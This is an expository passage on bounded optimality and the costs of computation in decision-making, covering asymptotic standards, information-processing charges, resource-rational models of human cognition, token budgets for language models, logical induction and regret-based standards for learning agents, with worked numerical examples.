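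The meaning of "bounded optimality" has shifted in the same way. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), a reissue of a 1987 paper, uses the term for a system that picks the most valuable reasoning strategy for the problem in front of it. One example is an intensive-care system that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition. A method based on random sampling is best when there is time, but a method that gives a rougher answer sooner becomes better if the patient suddenly deteriorates. This usage is closer to what Russell and Subramanian call metalevel rationality. Horvitz also acknowledged that someone has to cap the effort spent on choosing a strategy, because otherwise the agent must also reason about how to make that choice, and so on without end.

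Metareasoning also depends on some computations being worth more than others in a way the agent can learn or predict, according to Furcy's (1999) summary of a book by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The crazyhouse program had no quick way to make such predictions.

### Whether a single action can be bounded-rational

If computing is unlimited, judging actions is equivalent to judging policies, because the best policy takes a best action in every situation. The Bellman equation is the standard statement of this equivalence. A forum post, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, argues that the equivalence fails when computing is limited. In the post's example, an agent sees the output of a hash function, which scrambles a string so thoroughly that recovering the original is impractical. The agent has to guess how many times the letter e occurs in the original.

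The original is a random string of 128 characters, drawn from 16 possible ones, so each character appears 8 times on average and 8 is a sensible guess. (The post gives 32 because it divides the number of bits, not characters, by 16.) In the post's example the true number is 10, so perfect rationality requires the agent to answer 10. But no feasible program could answer correctly for more than a tiny fraction of such strings, and the best program presumably answers 8 for nearly all of them. The post concludes that we can call only a whole policy rational, never a single action.

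We could still call an action acceptable if the best program would take it, and 8 passes this test. But several programs may be best, and they may act differently. If the deadline in the earlier example falls at 3 seconds, the program that starts with r1 acts on r1's recommendation, while the program that runs only r2 does nothing. Both programs are bounded-optimal, so we need a further rule to judge the agent's behaviour at 3 seconds.

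Philosophers face the same problem when they judge people's rationality. Thorstad calls it the problem of rational irrationality. It sometimes seems rational for an agent with limited powers to deliberate in a way that leads it to act irrationally. One response is to weaken the norms for actions. Another is to count an action as rational whenever the deliberation behind it was rational. Thorstad defends a third, level separation, which assesses the action and the deliberation separately. The guess of 8 can then be the wrong answer and also the product of faultless reasoning, without contradiction.

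### Sorting the mail

To see how much a designer could gain by optimising the whole program, Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sends each letter to a bin. If the machine has no answer when the next letter arrives, it must put the current one in a reject bin. The arrival times are random, so this is a larger version of the three-procedure problem.

The procedures were 40 neural networks, with running times of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network running for t seconds reads the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t). That makes a one-second network 59% accurate, a two-second network 83% accurate and a five-second network 99% accurate. They compared four types of program:

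- the best sequence of networks;
- the best single network;
- the network whose running time equals the average gap between letters;
- the network that finishes before the next letter in 90% of cases.

All four could fall back on rejecting the letter. The score combined accuracy, the share of letters rejected and the speed of sorting.

The best sequence of networks and the best single network both scored highest at about 6 letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. Starting with a quick network gives the machine something to act on if the next letter comes early, which reduces rejections. As arrival times became more variable, the sequence's score hardly changed, but its advantage over the single network grew.

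Each of the two rules of thumb did well only for some gaps between letters. The 90% rule did badly when letters came every three seconds or less, but matched the best single network once the gap was over four seconds. Russell and Subramanian attribute this to the accuracy curve, which is almost flat after six seconds, so choosing a slightly wrong network makes little difference. The rule based on the average gap matched the best single network when letters came very fast, but did much worse when the gap was over five seconds.

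The best sequence must do at least as well as the best single network, because a single network is also a sequence. The simulation shows how large the gain is, but that depends on an accuracy curve that Russell and Subramanian assumed for convenience. The result also covers only programs assembled from these 40 networks, so a better network from outside the set might perform much better than the "optimal" sequence.

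Hüllermeier and colleagues describe a similar limit in machine learning. A perfectly rational predictor makes the best prediction for each case separately, while a learner restricted to a class of rules can at most find the one that does best on average. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a barometer shows which days those are, but the learner can only use rules that give the same forecast every day. Its best rule is to always forecast "no rain", which is right 70% of the time but wrong on every rainy day, even though the barometer showed it would rain.

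### Dependence on the machine

One objection to bounded optimality is that a faster computer can make a rational program irrational, even though the program hasn't changed. On the original machine, r2 is a best program and r3 is not. On a machine twice as fast, r3 finishes in 3.5 seconds and scores 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while r2 scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

Russell and Subramanian accept the dependence, since a standard that ignores the machine ends up demanding what no program can do. But they agree that results which hold for only one machine are of limited use, and they offer a looser standard called asymptotic bounded optimality. In its average-case form, a program l meets it in E on M if there is some constant k such that, for every program l′,

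V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E),

where kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. In words, the program would match any rival if it had a faster machine and the rival did not.

In the example with three procedures, running r3 alone meets this standard. On a machine 10% faster, r3 finishes in about 6.4 seconds and scores about 0.255, which beats the 0.25 of the best program on the original machine. Running r1 alone doesn't meet it, because its score can't exceed 0.2 however fast the machine is. The standard therefore allows a program to be slow by a constant factor, since a faster machine can make up for that, but it doesn't allow poor answers.

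A worst-case form, for environments of growing complexity, compares the programs' lowest scores at each level of complexity above some threshold. Computer scientists already compare algorithms this way. A good method sorts n items in a number of steps proportional to n log n, and a naive one in a number proportional to n². With a million items, the naive method needs a machine roughly 50,000 times faster to finish as quickly, and with a billion items, about 33 million times faster. No constant k is enough for every n, so the naive method fails. Russell and Subramanian proved that for problems where a program only has to produce a correct answer, and sooner is better, an algorithm is optimal in the classical sense exactly when it meets their worst-case standard.

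The definition doesn't limit the size of k, so a program that needs a machine 10^50 times faster could still qualify. This was also the complaint against calculative rationality. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets the definition "unless k were enormous". An evaluator who uses the asymptotic standard should therefore report k as well as the verdict.

In one case they could say how large k has to be. Suppose the designer doesn't know how time will affect the score. The designer can build a program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best one for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. This combined program needs a machine at most four times faster to match a program built for the actual deadline. It loses a factor of up to two because the actual deadline may fall between two powers of two, and another factor of up to two because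 it runs all the shorter programs first.

For the three procedures, this universal program does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs r1 for the next two deadlines, and then runs r3. On a machine four times faster, it has r1's answer after 0.5 seconds and r3's after 2.75, and it scores about 0.55. The best program on the slow machine scores only 0.25, but much of that gap comes from the difference in hardware. On equal hardware, the universal program scores lower than the best program, with 0.16 against 0.25 on the slow machine and 0.55 against 0.58 on the fast one.

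### Finding the best program

Another objection is that hardly anyone can build a bounded-optimal agent. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016), which proposes a different standard for agents with limited time to learn, says that bounded optimality removes the arbitrariness of other standards because the evaluator has no threshold to set. It adds that this seems to make bounded optimality less applicable, and cites the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein's view that there are very few successful examples.

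Russell and Subramanian reply by showing how to construct the best program under different time pressures. If the deadline is known, the best program is the single best procedure that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty, which has to be chosen separately, it is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty. Unpredictable deadlines are harder because the best program may be a sequence of procedures. They showed that the designer can ignore any sequence in which quality falls, but that still leaves 2^n sequences of n procedures, or about a trillion for the 40 networks. Their method builds the best sequence incrementally, keeping a table of the best way to reach each procedure at each time, and takes about 1.3 million steps for the 40 networks.

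The designer doesn't need perfect information about the procedures either. Suppose a learning algorithm has produced procedures whose quality is within ε of the best possible for their running times, and has estimated their quality to within δ. Russell and Subramanian proved that the resulting program then scores at most ε + 2δ below the optimum. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the most it can lose is 0.04. (The learning algorithm meets its error limits only with high probability, so the guarantee is also probabilistic.)

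These results cover very simple agents, and Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the designer can choose from a larger range of programs. Tools that automatically choose and tune machine-learning methods illustrate this difficulty. Some already control their own search. ML-Plan, for example, uses the data and the results of its search so far to decide when to stop looking for new methods and start choosing among the best ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues suspect that no existing tool controls its search in a provably optimal way.

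The objection therefore counts against bounded optimality as a design goal, but less against using it to compare programs, because V(Agent(l, M), E) ranks any two programs even if nobody knows the best one. We could establish that r3 beats r1 by 0.21 to 0.16 without knowing that r2 exists, though we couldn't tell how much room for improvement was left.

### The designer's problem

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that bounded optimality moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer. The designer has to find the best of an enormous number of programs, and bounded optimality gives no guidance on how to do that with limited computing power.

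In one of their examples, one option pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. If this is the only decision the agent will ever face, the bounded-optimal program has the right choice built in and needs no computation. But nobody knows which program that is, so the designer can't use the standard to pick one.

The difficulty is smaller if the agent will face many such bets on different remote digits. No program of reasonable size can store all the answers, and as far as anyone knows, no fast program can predict the digits better than chance. Taking the digit therefore pays 0.5 on average, so the designer can recommend always taking the 0.6 without computing any digits. This verdict depends largely on the set of environments, and a designer who specifies only the one case gets a useless verdict.

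Judging programs also resolves some contradictions. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an offer in which a safe option pays 1/2, while a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. No agent can consistently know the value of both options and take the higher one. If it takes the safe option, the risky option is worth 1, and if it takes the risky option, that option is worth 0. A designer choosing between two deterministic programs avoids this contradiction, because the program that takes the safe option scores 1/2 and the other scores 0. Oesterheld and colleagues warn, however, that the designer may face similar paradoxes, for instance if the payoffs depend on a prediction of which program the designer will pick. Their alternative standard applies to agents that learn over an endless series of decisions, and it guarantees good behaviour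 only in the long run.

The designer does have one advantage over the agent, which is that designing has to be done only once. A mail sorter that handles 6 letters a minute makes 8,640 decisions a day. Spread over one day's letters, the 1.3 million steps needed to find its best sequence come to about 150 per letter. If an agent will make only one decision, the steps can't be spread out, and the designer faces the agent's own problem of how long to think before settling on an answer.

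## Deciding how computation is charged for

How long an agent should think depends on what it loses by thinking. Horvitz splits the value of a piece of reasoning into what the agent gains from better information about the problem and what it loses through the reasoning itself. For a medical system, the losses include the delay before a doctor can act and the doctor's inability to understand the reasons for the system's recommendation. The way these losses are counted can change which program is best.

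### Deadlines, charges per second and memory limits

Suppose procedure i takes t_i seconds and has quality q_i. With a fixed deadline D, it scores q_i if t_i ≤ D and 0 otherwise. With a charge of c per second, it scores

q_i − c·t_i.

The table applies both models to the three procedures from the deadline example, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The last column uses a charge that grows with the square of the running time.

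| Procedure | Deadline of 6 seconds | 0.05 per second | 0.01 × seconds² |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| r2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| r3 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The deadline makes r2 the best procedure, while the charge per second makes r3 the best. No charge per second would make r2 alone the best. Each procedure delivers 0.1 of quality per second of running time, so r3 is best at any charge below 0.1, and above 0.1 all three are worse than doing nothing.

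The squared charge gives these procedures the same scores as an unknown deadline that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds. A procedure that runs for t seconds has quality t/10 and misses the deadline with probability t/10, so it loses 0.01t² on average, which equals the squared charge.

A charge per second of computation often reflects what else the agent could do with the time. Suppose an agent works through a long queue of similar decisions and needs 3 seconds to carry out each one. It earns 0.2 every 5 seconds with r1, 0.5 every 8 seconds with r2, and 0.7 every 10 seconds with r3. The best rate is 0.07 per second, so each extra second spent on one decision loses the agent about 0.07 in later rewards. An evaluator can calculate this opportunity cost from the task alone.

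A limit on memory or program size excludes programs, as a deadline does. The best program is then

argmax V(Agent(l, M), E) over programs l with size(l) ≤ m.

Suppose r3 needs 6 megabytes of memory and r2 needs 2. On a machine with 4 megabytes, r3 does not fit, so r2 is better however much time there is. If the agent can instead rent memory at 0.03 per megabyte and time is free, r3 scores 0.7 − 0.18 = 0.52 and r2 scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44, so r3 is better.

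### Charging for information processing

Running times and memory use depend on the machine. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, proposed a more abstract charge. Their agent has a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each choice if the agent doesn't deliberate. Deliberation changes these probabilities to p, and the agent pays for the change. The best p maximises

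Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far p is from the default. The larger β is, the cheaper it is to depart from the default. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0 the agent follows its default, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality.

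Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down possibilities. The cost depends only on probabilities, is higher for less probable outcomes, and is the same whether the narrowing happens in one step or several. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one therefore costs as much as halving the set three times. They motivate this cost with an example from physics, in which pushing a gas molecule into a smaller part of a box takes work. Turning over a coin and turning a train around each fix one bit of information, but turning the train takes more work. The assumptions determine the form of the cost but not its size, which β sets.

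An agent has three options with utilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, a uniform default and β = 5. The exponentials of β times utility are about 2.7, 12.2 and 33.1, and dividing each by their sum gives choice probabilities of about 0.06, 0.25 and 0.69. Expected utility is 0.62 and the information charge is 0.07, which leaves 0.55. Always taking the best option would give 0.70 minus a charge of 0.22, or 0.48, and staying with the default would give 0.47. The choice probabilities above maximize expected utility minus the information charge, even though the agent takes the worst option 6% of the time.

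The result also depends on the default. If the default puts probability 0.9 on the worst option and 0.05 on each of the others, the optimal policy takes the worst option 52% of the time and the best option 35% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who infers preferences from choices. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that proposals for aligning AI systems have begun to use models with cognitive costs, because the people these systems should serve have limited cognitive abilities. An assistant that watched this agent and assumed a uniform default would conclude that the agent slightly prefers the worst option to the best.

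An information charge can also be a poor measure of computing effort. An agent that starts from even odds and determines one binary digit of π is charged for one bit, or about 0.14 in utility if β = 5. The charge is the same for the tenth digit as for one too remote for any computer to reach.

### Computational rationality

Psychologists use models of limited computation to explain how people behave. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) applies bounded optimality to the human mind. A theorist specifies a machine and the programs it can run, the environments it has adapted to, and a utility function. The theorist then finds the program with the highest expected utility and compares its behaviour with what people do. The model accounts for the use of computation through restrictions on the machine, such as how long each mental operation takes and which operations can run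 at the same time.

Lewis and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people name the pitch of a tone aloud and press a button in response to a pattern they see. Participants earn more for fast responses and lose points if they press the button before speaking. Two theories of the mind differ on whether people can select both responses at once or must select them one after the other. Lewis and colleagues describe how to find the best program under each theory and compare the predicted response times with the observed ones.

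To see how a restriction leads to a prediction, suppose a participant loses 1 point for each 100 milliseconds between the two responses and 10 points for reversing their order. A participant with noisy timing might reverse the order 20% of the time with a gap of 50 milliseconds, 5% with 150 and 1% with 250. The expected losses are 2.5, 2.0 and 2.6 points, so 150 milliseconds is the best of the three. A participant with steadier timing, who reversed the order only 2% of the time with a gap of 50 milliseconds, would lose 0.7 points on average with that gap and should use it.

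Samuel Gershman, Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum also use the name "computational rationality" for an approach that covers both minds and machines. Riedl draws on this approach in *Rationality as Relevance Realization* (2022) to argue that many heuristics that lead to biases are optimal once computation counts against the agent.

### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, put the cost into the formula explicitly. For a brain B in an environment E, the best heuristic is

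h* = argmax_{h ∈ H_B} { E[u(result)] − E[cost] },

where H_B is the set of heuristics the brain can execute. The cost is the opportunity cost of the time and mental resources that the heuristic uses.

Their method has five steps, which we can illustrate with the anchoring bias, people's tendency to give numerical estimates too close to their first guess.

1. Define the problem. Here, a person has to estimate the year of an event.
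2. Propose a class of algorithms and their costs. Suppose the person starts with a guess that is 16 years off and can adjust it repeatedly, halving the error each time. Each year of error costs 1 point and each adjustment costs 1.5.
3. Find the best algorithm in the class. With zero to four adjustments, the total cost is 16, 9.5, 7, 6.5 and 7 points, so the person should stop after three. The estimate is then still 2 years off, on the side of the first guess.
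4. Test the predictions. If an adjustment cost 3 points, the person should stop after two and be 4 years off, so the bias should grow when time is more expensive.
5. Revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind if the predictions fail, and repeat. The analysis can stop once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still deviate from the predictions.

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) concluded from experiments on anchoring that people adapt how many adjustments they make, and that their trade-off between speed and accuracy is close to optimal.

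Other comparisons give more mixed results. Lieder and Griffiths report a planning study in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, but chose the same planning operation as the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. People can therefore come fairly close to the optimal score while thinking quite differently from the optimal program. In simple perceptual tasks, people gather more evidence than is optimal before deciding.

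Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a way to generate models of the mind, not as a new standard for assessing human judgment. If such a model fits people's behavior well, that is evidence about which mechanism they use. Whether it also excuses their mistakes is a separate question, which depends on whether the model's penalties for computation reflect real demands on people.

### Costs fitted after the fact

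One objection to the fifth step is that researchers may be able to make any behaviour look rational if they revise the assumed costs whenever people seem to behave irrationally. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) acknowledge that in their method "the optimality assumption is maintained (but not tested)". When people's behaviour doesn't match a prediction, they revise their theory of the limits.

An observer who can adjust one number after seeing the agent's behaviour can justify any of the three procedures, or doing nothing. Suppose the charge is a times the square of the running time. Then r3 is best when a is below about 0.008, r2 between about 0.008 and 0.014, and r1 from there up to 0.05. Above 0.05, the agent should do nothing. A constant charge per second is more restrictive, because it can never make r2 the only best option.

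Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, show how a fitted model can still be open to refutation. They gave 30 people five puzzles, four of which the people had practised. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct, and people had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds to respond. Using the information charge, they estimated a default for each person, a value of β for each time limit, and a utility for each answer to each puzzle. The model fitted closely, with an average error of 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a version without the default. The fitted β rose with the time available, so people relied more on their default when they had less time.

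With a single time limit, this model could have fitted almost any choices, because each answer's utility can be set to match whatever people did. The three limits restrict it, since only β can change between them and the utilities must stay the same. That leaves about 37 adjustable numbers, besides the default, to account for 105 independent proportions. The model would have failed if, relative to the default, people had favoured answer A over answer B when rushed and B over A when they had more time.

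But the experiment doesn't show that people were rational by the puzzle's own scoring, because the utilities were fitted to their choices. For the practised puzzles, the correct answer did have the highest fitted utility. A stricter test would set the utility of the correct answer to 1 and of all others to 0. People would then have to choose the wrong answers in the same proportions to one another as they do by default. Ortega and Stocker's results suggest that they didn't, since people particularly avoided the answer to the most common puzzle when it was wrong.

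### Measuring the price of time in chess

The best reply to the objection is to measure the charge for computation without using the behaviour it is supposed to explain. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 12.5 million online games. It groups positions by how good they are and how much time is left on the clock, then counts how often the player to move went on to win. The charge for time is the drop in this win rate as the clock runs down. For example, if players in equally good positions win 50% of games with 60 seconds left and 46% with 40 seconds left, the charge for thinking for those 20 seconds is 4 percentage points. Thinking that long is worthwhile only if it leads to a move that raises the chance of winning by more than that.

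To estimate the benefit of thinking, Russek and colleagues compared the move a chess engine chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a deep search. They measured the difference in the moves' values on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Players thought longer when the benefit was greater. As it went from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in games where each player had 60 seconds, and by about 6.7 seconds in 600-second games. Thinking time grew more slowly at high benefits, as the measured time penalties predict, because each further second carries a larger penalty than the one before. Stronger players adjusted their thinking time to the benefit somewhat more.

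Some results didn't fit the model. The measured value of time implies that players should speed up steadily as their time runs out, but they were slowest in the middle of the game. They also moved at different speeds in games that started with different amounts of time on the clock, even when they had the same time left and equally good positions. The model also needs one adjustable number to convert the engine's search time into human thinking time, so the study tests the pattern of thinking times better than their absolute length.

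The measured value of time also depends on how people usually play. Saving a second helps a player only as far as they use it well later, so a player who would waste it loses little by using it now. The study therefore shows that players respond sensibly to the value of time given how people normally use their clocks, but not that they manage the whole clock optimally.

### The intractability objection

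Another objection is that finding the best trade-off between the quality of a decision and the computation it takes may itself require too much computation. Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is NP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case. An agent that also has to weigh how much computation each way of thinking uses has an even harder problem.

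Lewis and colleagues reply that the theorist finds the best program and the agent only runs it. Lieder and Griffiths say that for most human decisions, evolution, development and learning have already found a good heuristic. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, answer that this only moves the problem from the agent to those processes. They describe evolution's task as finding a cognitive architecture whose average performance reaches some minimum and whose resource use stays within some limit. They prove that this task is NP-hard too for resource-rational architectures by translating a known NP-hard problem into it, so a fast general solution to evolution's task would also solve the known problem quickly. The proof doesn't assume that evolution optimizes, because the required minimum can be far below the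 optimum.

By the same analysis, a classical maximiser of expected utility is easy to evolve, because a short program can try every combination of actions and situations and pick the best. That program takes impractically long to run, so the agent has to do the hard computation rather than evolution.

These proofs concern the hardest cases, and evolution only had to deal with the cases that arose. Rich and colleagues themselves suggest that the world may be "friendly", in that minds can solve most of the problems they face. Still, their result means that nobody can assume an agent is resource-rational just because evolution or training had a long time to work on it. The result matters less when an evaluator is only comparing existing programs, as does the difficulty of finding a bounded-optimal program. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) makes a related distinction between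 which departure from full Bayesian reasoning is optimal and what a computational procedure can carry out at all.

### Tokens and budgets

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, including tokens the model generates while reasoning. This is a charge per unit of computation. Developers can also cap the number of tokens, which works like a fixed deadline.

Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens, 75% with 5,000 and 80% with 20,000. Tokens cost $10 per million, and a correct answer is worth $1. After subtracting the token costs of $0.01, $0.05 and $0.20, the three settings are worth $0.59, $0.70 and $0.60 per question, so 5,000 tokens is best. If the price falls to a tenth, they are worth about $0.60, $0.75 and $0.78, and 20,000 tokens is best. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, only the 1,000-token setting is possible.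 An evaluator who compares models therefore has to state the price, the cap and the value of a correct answer, as well as any charge for the user's waiting time.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* distinguishes resource limits from resource budgets for AI agents that work on long tasks. An operating system can stop a program that exceeds a limit, but it cannot represent whether continuing is worthwhile. The article lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents, and argues that an agent's resource use should depend on the value of its goal. Suppose an agent has used 30,000 of its 50,000 permitted tokens on a task worth $1, and another 10,000 tokens would cost $0.10 and raise its chance of success by one percentage point. The limit allows it to continue, but the expected gain is only $0.01, so it should stop.

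## Setting a standard for agents that learn

The agent in the token example should stop because another 10,000 tokens would raise its chance of success by only one percentage point. Agents usually have to learn such figures from experience, and they make mistakes while learning. A learner that will improve can look the same after one decision as one that never will, so standards for learners apply to a long sequence of decisions.

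In the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and the 10^100th binary digit of π, expected utility theory offers no guidance except to compute the digit, because it normally assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can give an agent the right odds on every mathematical claim at the first attempt. But an agent that faces many such choices can learn that remote digits average 0.5, and a standard can require it to act on that eventually.

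### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent missed compared with the best alternative in a fixed comparison set H. After T rounds it is

R_T = max_{h ∈ H} Σ r_t(h) − Σ r_t,

where r_t is the agent's reward in round t and r_t(h) is what policy h would have earned. A common requirement is that average regret vanish, so that R_T/T falls to zero (or below) as T grows.

Suppose the comparison set contains "always take the 0.6" and "always take the digit". Over 1,000 rounds, the first earns 600 and the second about 500. An agent that alternates between them earns about 550, so its regret stays at about 0.05 per round. An agent that takes the digit 40 times and then settles on the 0.6 has a total regret of about 4, however long the series runs.

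Whether an agent meets the standard depends on which policies are in the comparison set. A policy that predicted every digit correctly would earn 0.8 per round on average, by taking the digit when it is 1 and the 0.6 when it is 0. If the set included that policy, any agent that couldn't predict the digits would have an average regret of at least 0.2.

How fast average regret vanishes also matters. If total regret grows like √T over T rounds, average regret is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why a standard that ignores this speed does little to limit computation. A designer can take a learner that needs very long calculations and postpone each one until so much data has arrived that the calculation is short by comparison. Average regret still vanishes, but much later. Kosoy and Pathak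 therefore call a learner efficient only if it runs in polynomial time and its regret grows no faster than T^(1−α), for some fixed α above zero, times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

### Logical induction

An agent that bets on digits needs probabilities for mathematical claims. Ordinary probability theory can't provide useful ones, because it requires every provable statement in arithmetic to be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a computer can meet, which treats probabilities as market prices. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. A slow deductive process publishes theorems as the market runs. Traders are strategies for buying and selling shares, and an efficient trader can work out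 its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. At each point, the possible gains and losses include those under every outcome that the theorems published so far still allow. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 and then gains 50 cents a day without limit, so these prices fail the criterion. If the prices after the proof were instead 50, 75, 87.5 cents and so on, with the error halving each day, the trader would gain only another dollar in total from its later purchases, and the criterion allows errors like these.

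Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion, and they derived many other properties from it. For example, prices must settle down. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 50 and back, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 10 cents each time. Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are found. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear for a very long time. If distant decimal digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Levine suggests that an agent use such prices to decide how confident to be about an unfamiliar program's behaviour before a proof is available.

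The market also has to price sentences about itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Buyers would profit at any price below 50 cents, and sellers would profit at any price above it. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must therefore place no order at some price in between.

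They also list the algorithm's drawbacks: it wastes computing power, doesn't choose what to think about, and gives guarantees that hold only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take. It also doesn't specify how to make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues note that maximising expected utility with these probabilities fails because the agent's beliefs about options it doesn't take can stay wrong. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wrongly expects to get nothing if it takes the $10. It takes the $5 every time, so bets on what happens if it takes the $10 never pay out, and no trader can profit by correcting the mistake.

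### Estimates, promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the idea of a market to decisions. In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, picks one, and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate e_t of that reward. A hypothesis is a rival program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The standard doesn't depend on the rewards of options the agent didn't take.

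The agent must meet two conditions. One is that it doesn't overestimate, so in the limit

(1/T) Σ (e_t − r_t) ≤ 0.

This does not restrict the agent's choices, since an agent that always takes the worst option can still estimate its reward accurately.

The other condition is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It can do so a finite number of times without a reason. If it keeps doing so forever, it needs evidence from a test set M, which consists of rounds in which it took the option that the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is

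Σ_{t ∈ M} (r_t − promise_t),

and at the times of rejection this record must fall towards minus infinity. An agent that meets both conditions for every hypothesis in a class is a "boundedly rational inductive agent" for that class.

Suppose the agent chooses in each round between a remote digit of π and a sure option whose reward alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the sure option and promises its exact reward. Its record never falls below zero, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.3 in the 0.3 rounds and 0.6 in the 0.6 rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average and its record keeps rising, so the estimates must also reach 0.49. The same argument works for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. The estimates therefore approach at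 least 0.5 in the 0.3 rounds and 0.6 in the 0.6 rounds, or 0.55 on average. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn 0.55 on average, which requires taking the digit in nearly all the 0.3 rounds and the sure option in nearly all the 0.6 rounds. Always taking the sure option would earn 0.45 on average, and always taking the digit would earn 0.5.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that gives a reward of at least L_t in each round, its average reward must eventually match the average of L_t. Its average reward must also eventually match the mean reward of an option whose rewards are random, or merely unpredictable with the agent's computing power.

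A simpler standard would have the agent try several policies and follow whichever earned the most in its trials. This fails if the policies are tried in rounds that offer different rewards. Suppose odd rounds offer 0.2 or 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 or 0.9. One policy takes the largest number. A worse policy takes the smallest number above 0.5, or the largest number if none is above 0.5. If the agent tries the better policy only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, they earn 0.4 and 0.6 per round, respectively, and the agent picks the worse one. Promises correct for this. The better policy can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds, and since it always earns what it promises, the agent can't keep rejecting it.

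### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account, and in each round it bids the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winning hypothesis then pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round, for example 1/(t·i²) in round t for the ith hypothesis on the list.

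The allowances must meet two requirements. First, each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, so that a lack of funds never permanently keeps a hypothesis from being tested. A hypothesis that the agent keeps rejecting will then have lost nearly everything it received, which is the evidence that coverage requires. Second, the average amount given out per round must shrink to zero, because the total given out limits how much the agent can overestimate.

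Suppose one hypothesis with plenty of money always promises and delivers 0.6, while the first hypothesis on the list always promises 1 and delivers nothing. The useless hypothesis wins only when its balance exceeds 0.6, and it then loses the whole balance. With the allowance above, it wins about 15 of the first 10,000 rounds and less and less often after that.

Good hypotheses also have to wait. If the tenth hypothesis recommends an option with a reward of 0.9, it needs more than 10^25 rounds to accumulate the 0.6 it needs to win for the first time. An allowance of 1/(√t·i²) also meets both requirements and cuts the wait to under 1,000 rounds, but the useless hypothesis then wins more than 300 of the first 10,000 rounds. Both agents meet the standard, so it doesn't settle this trade-off.

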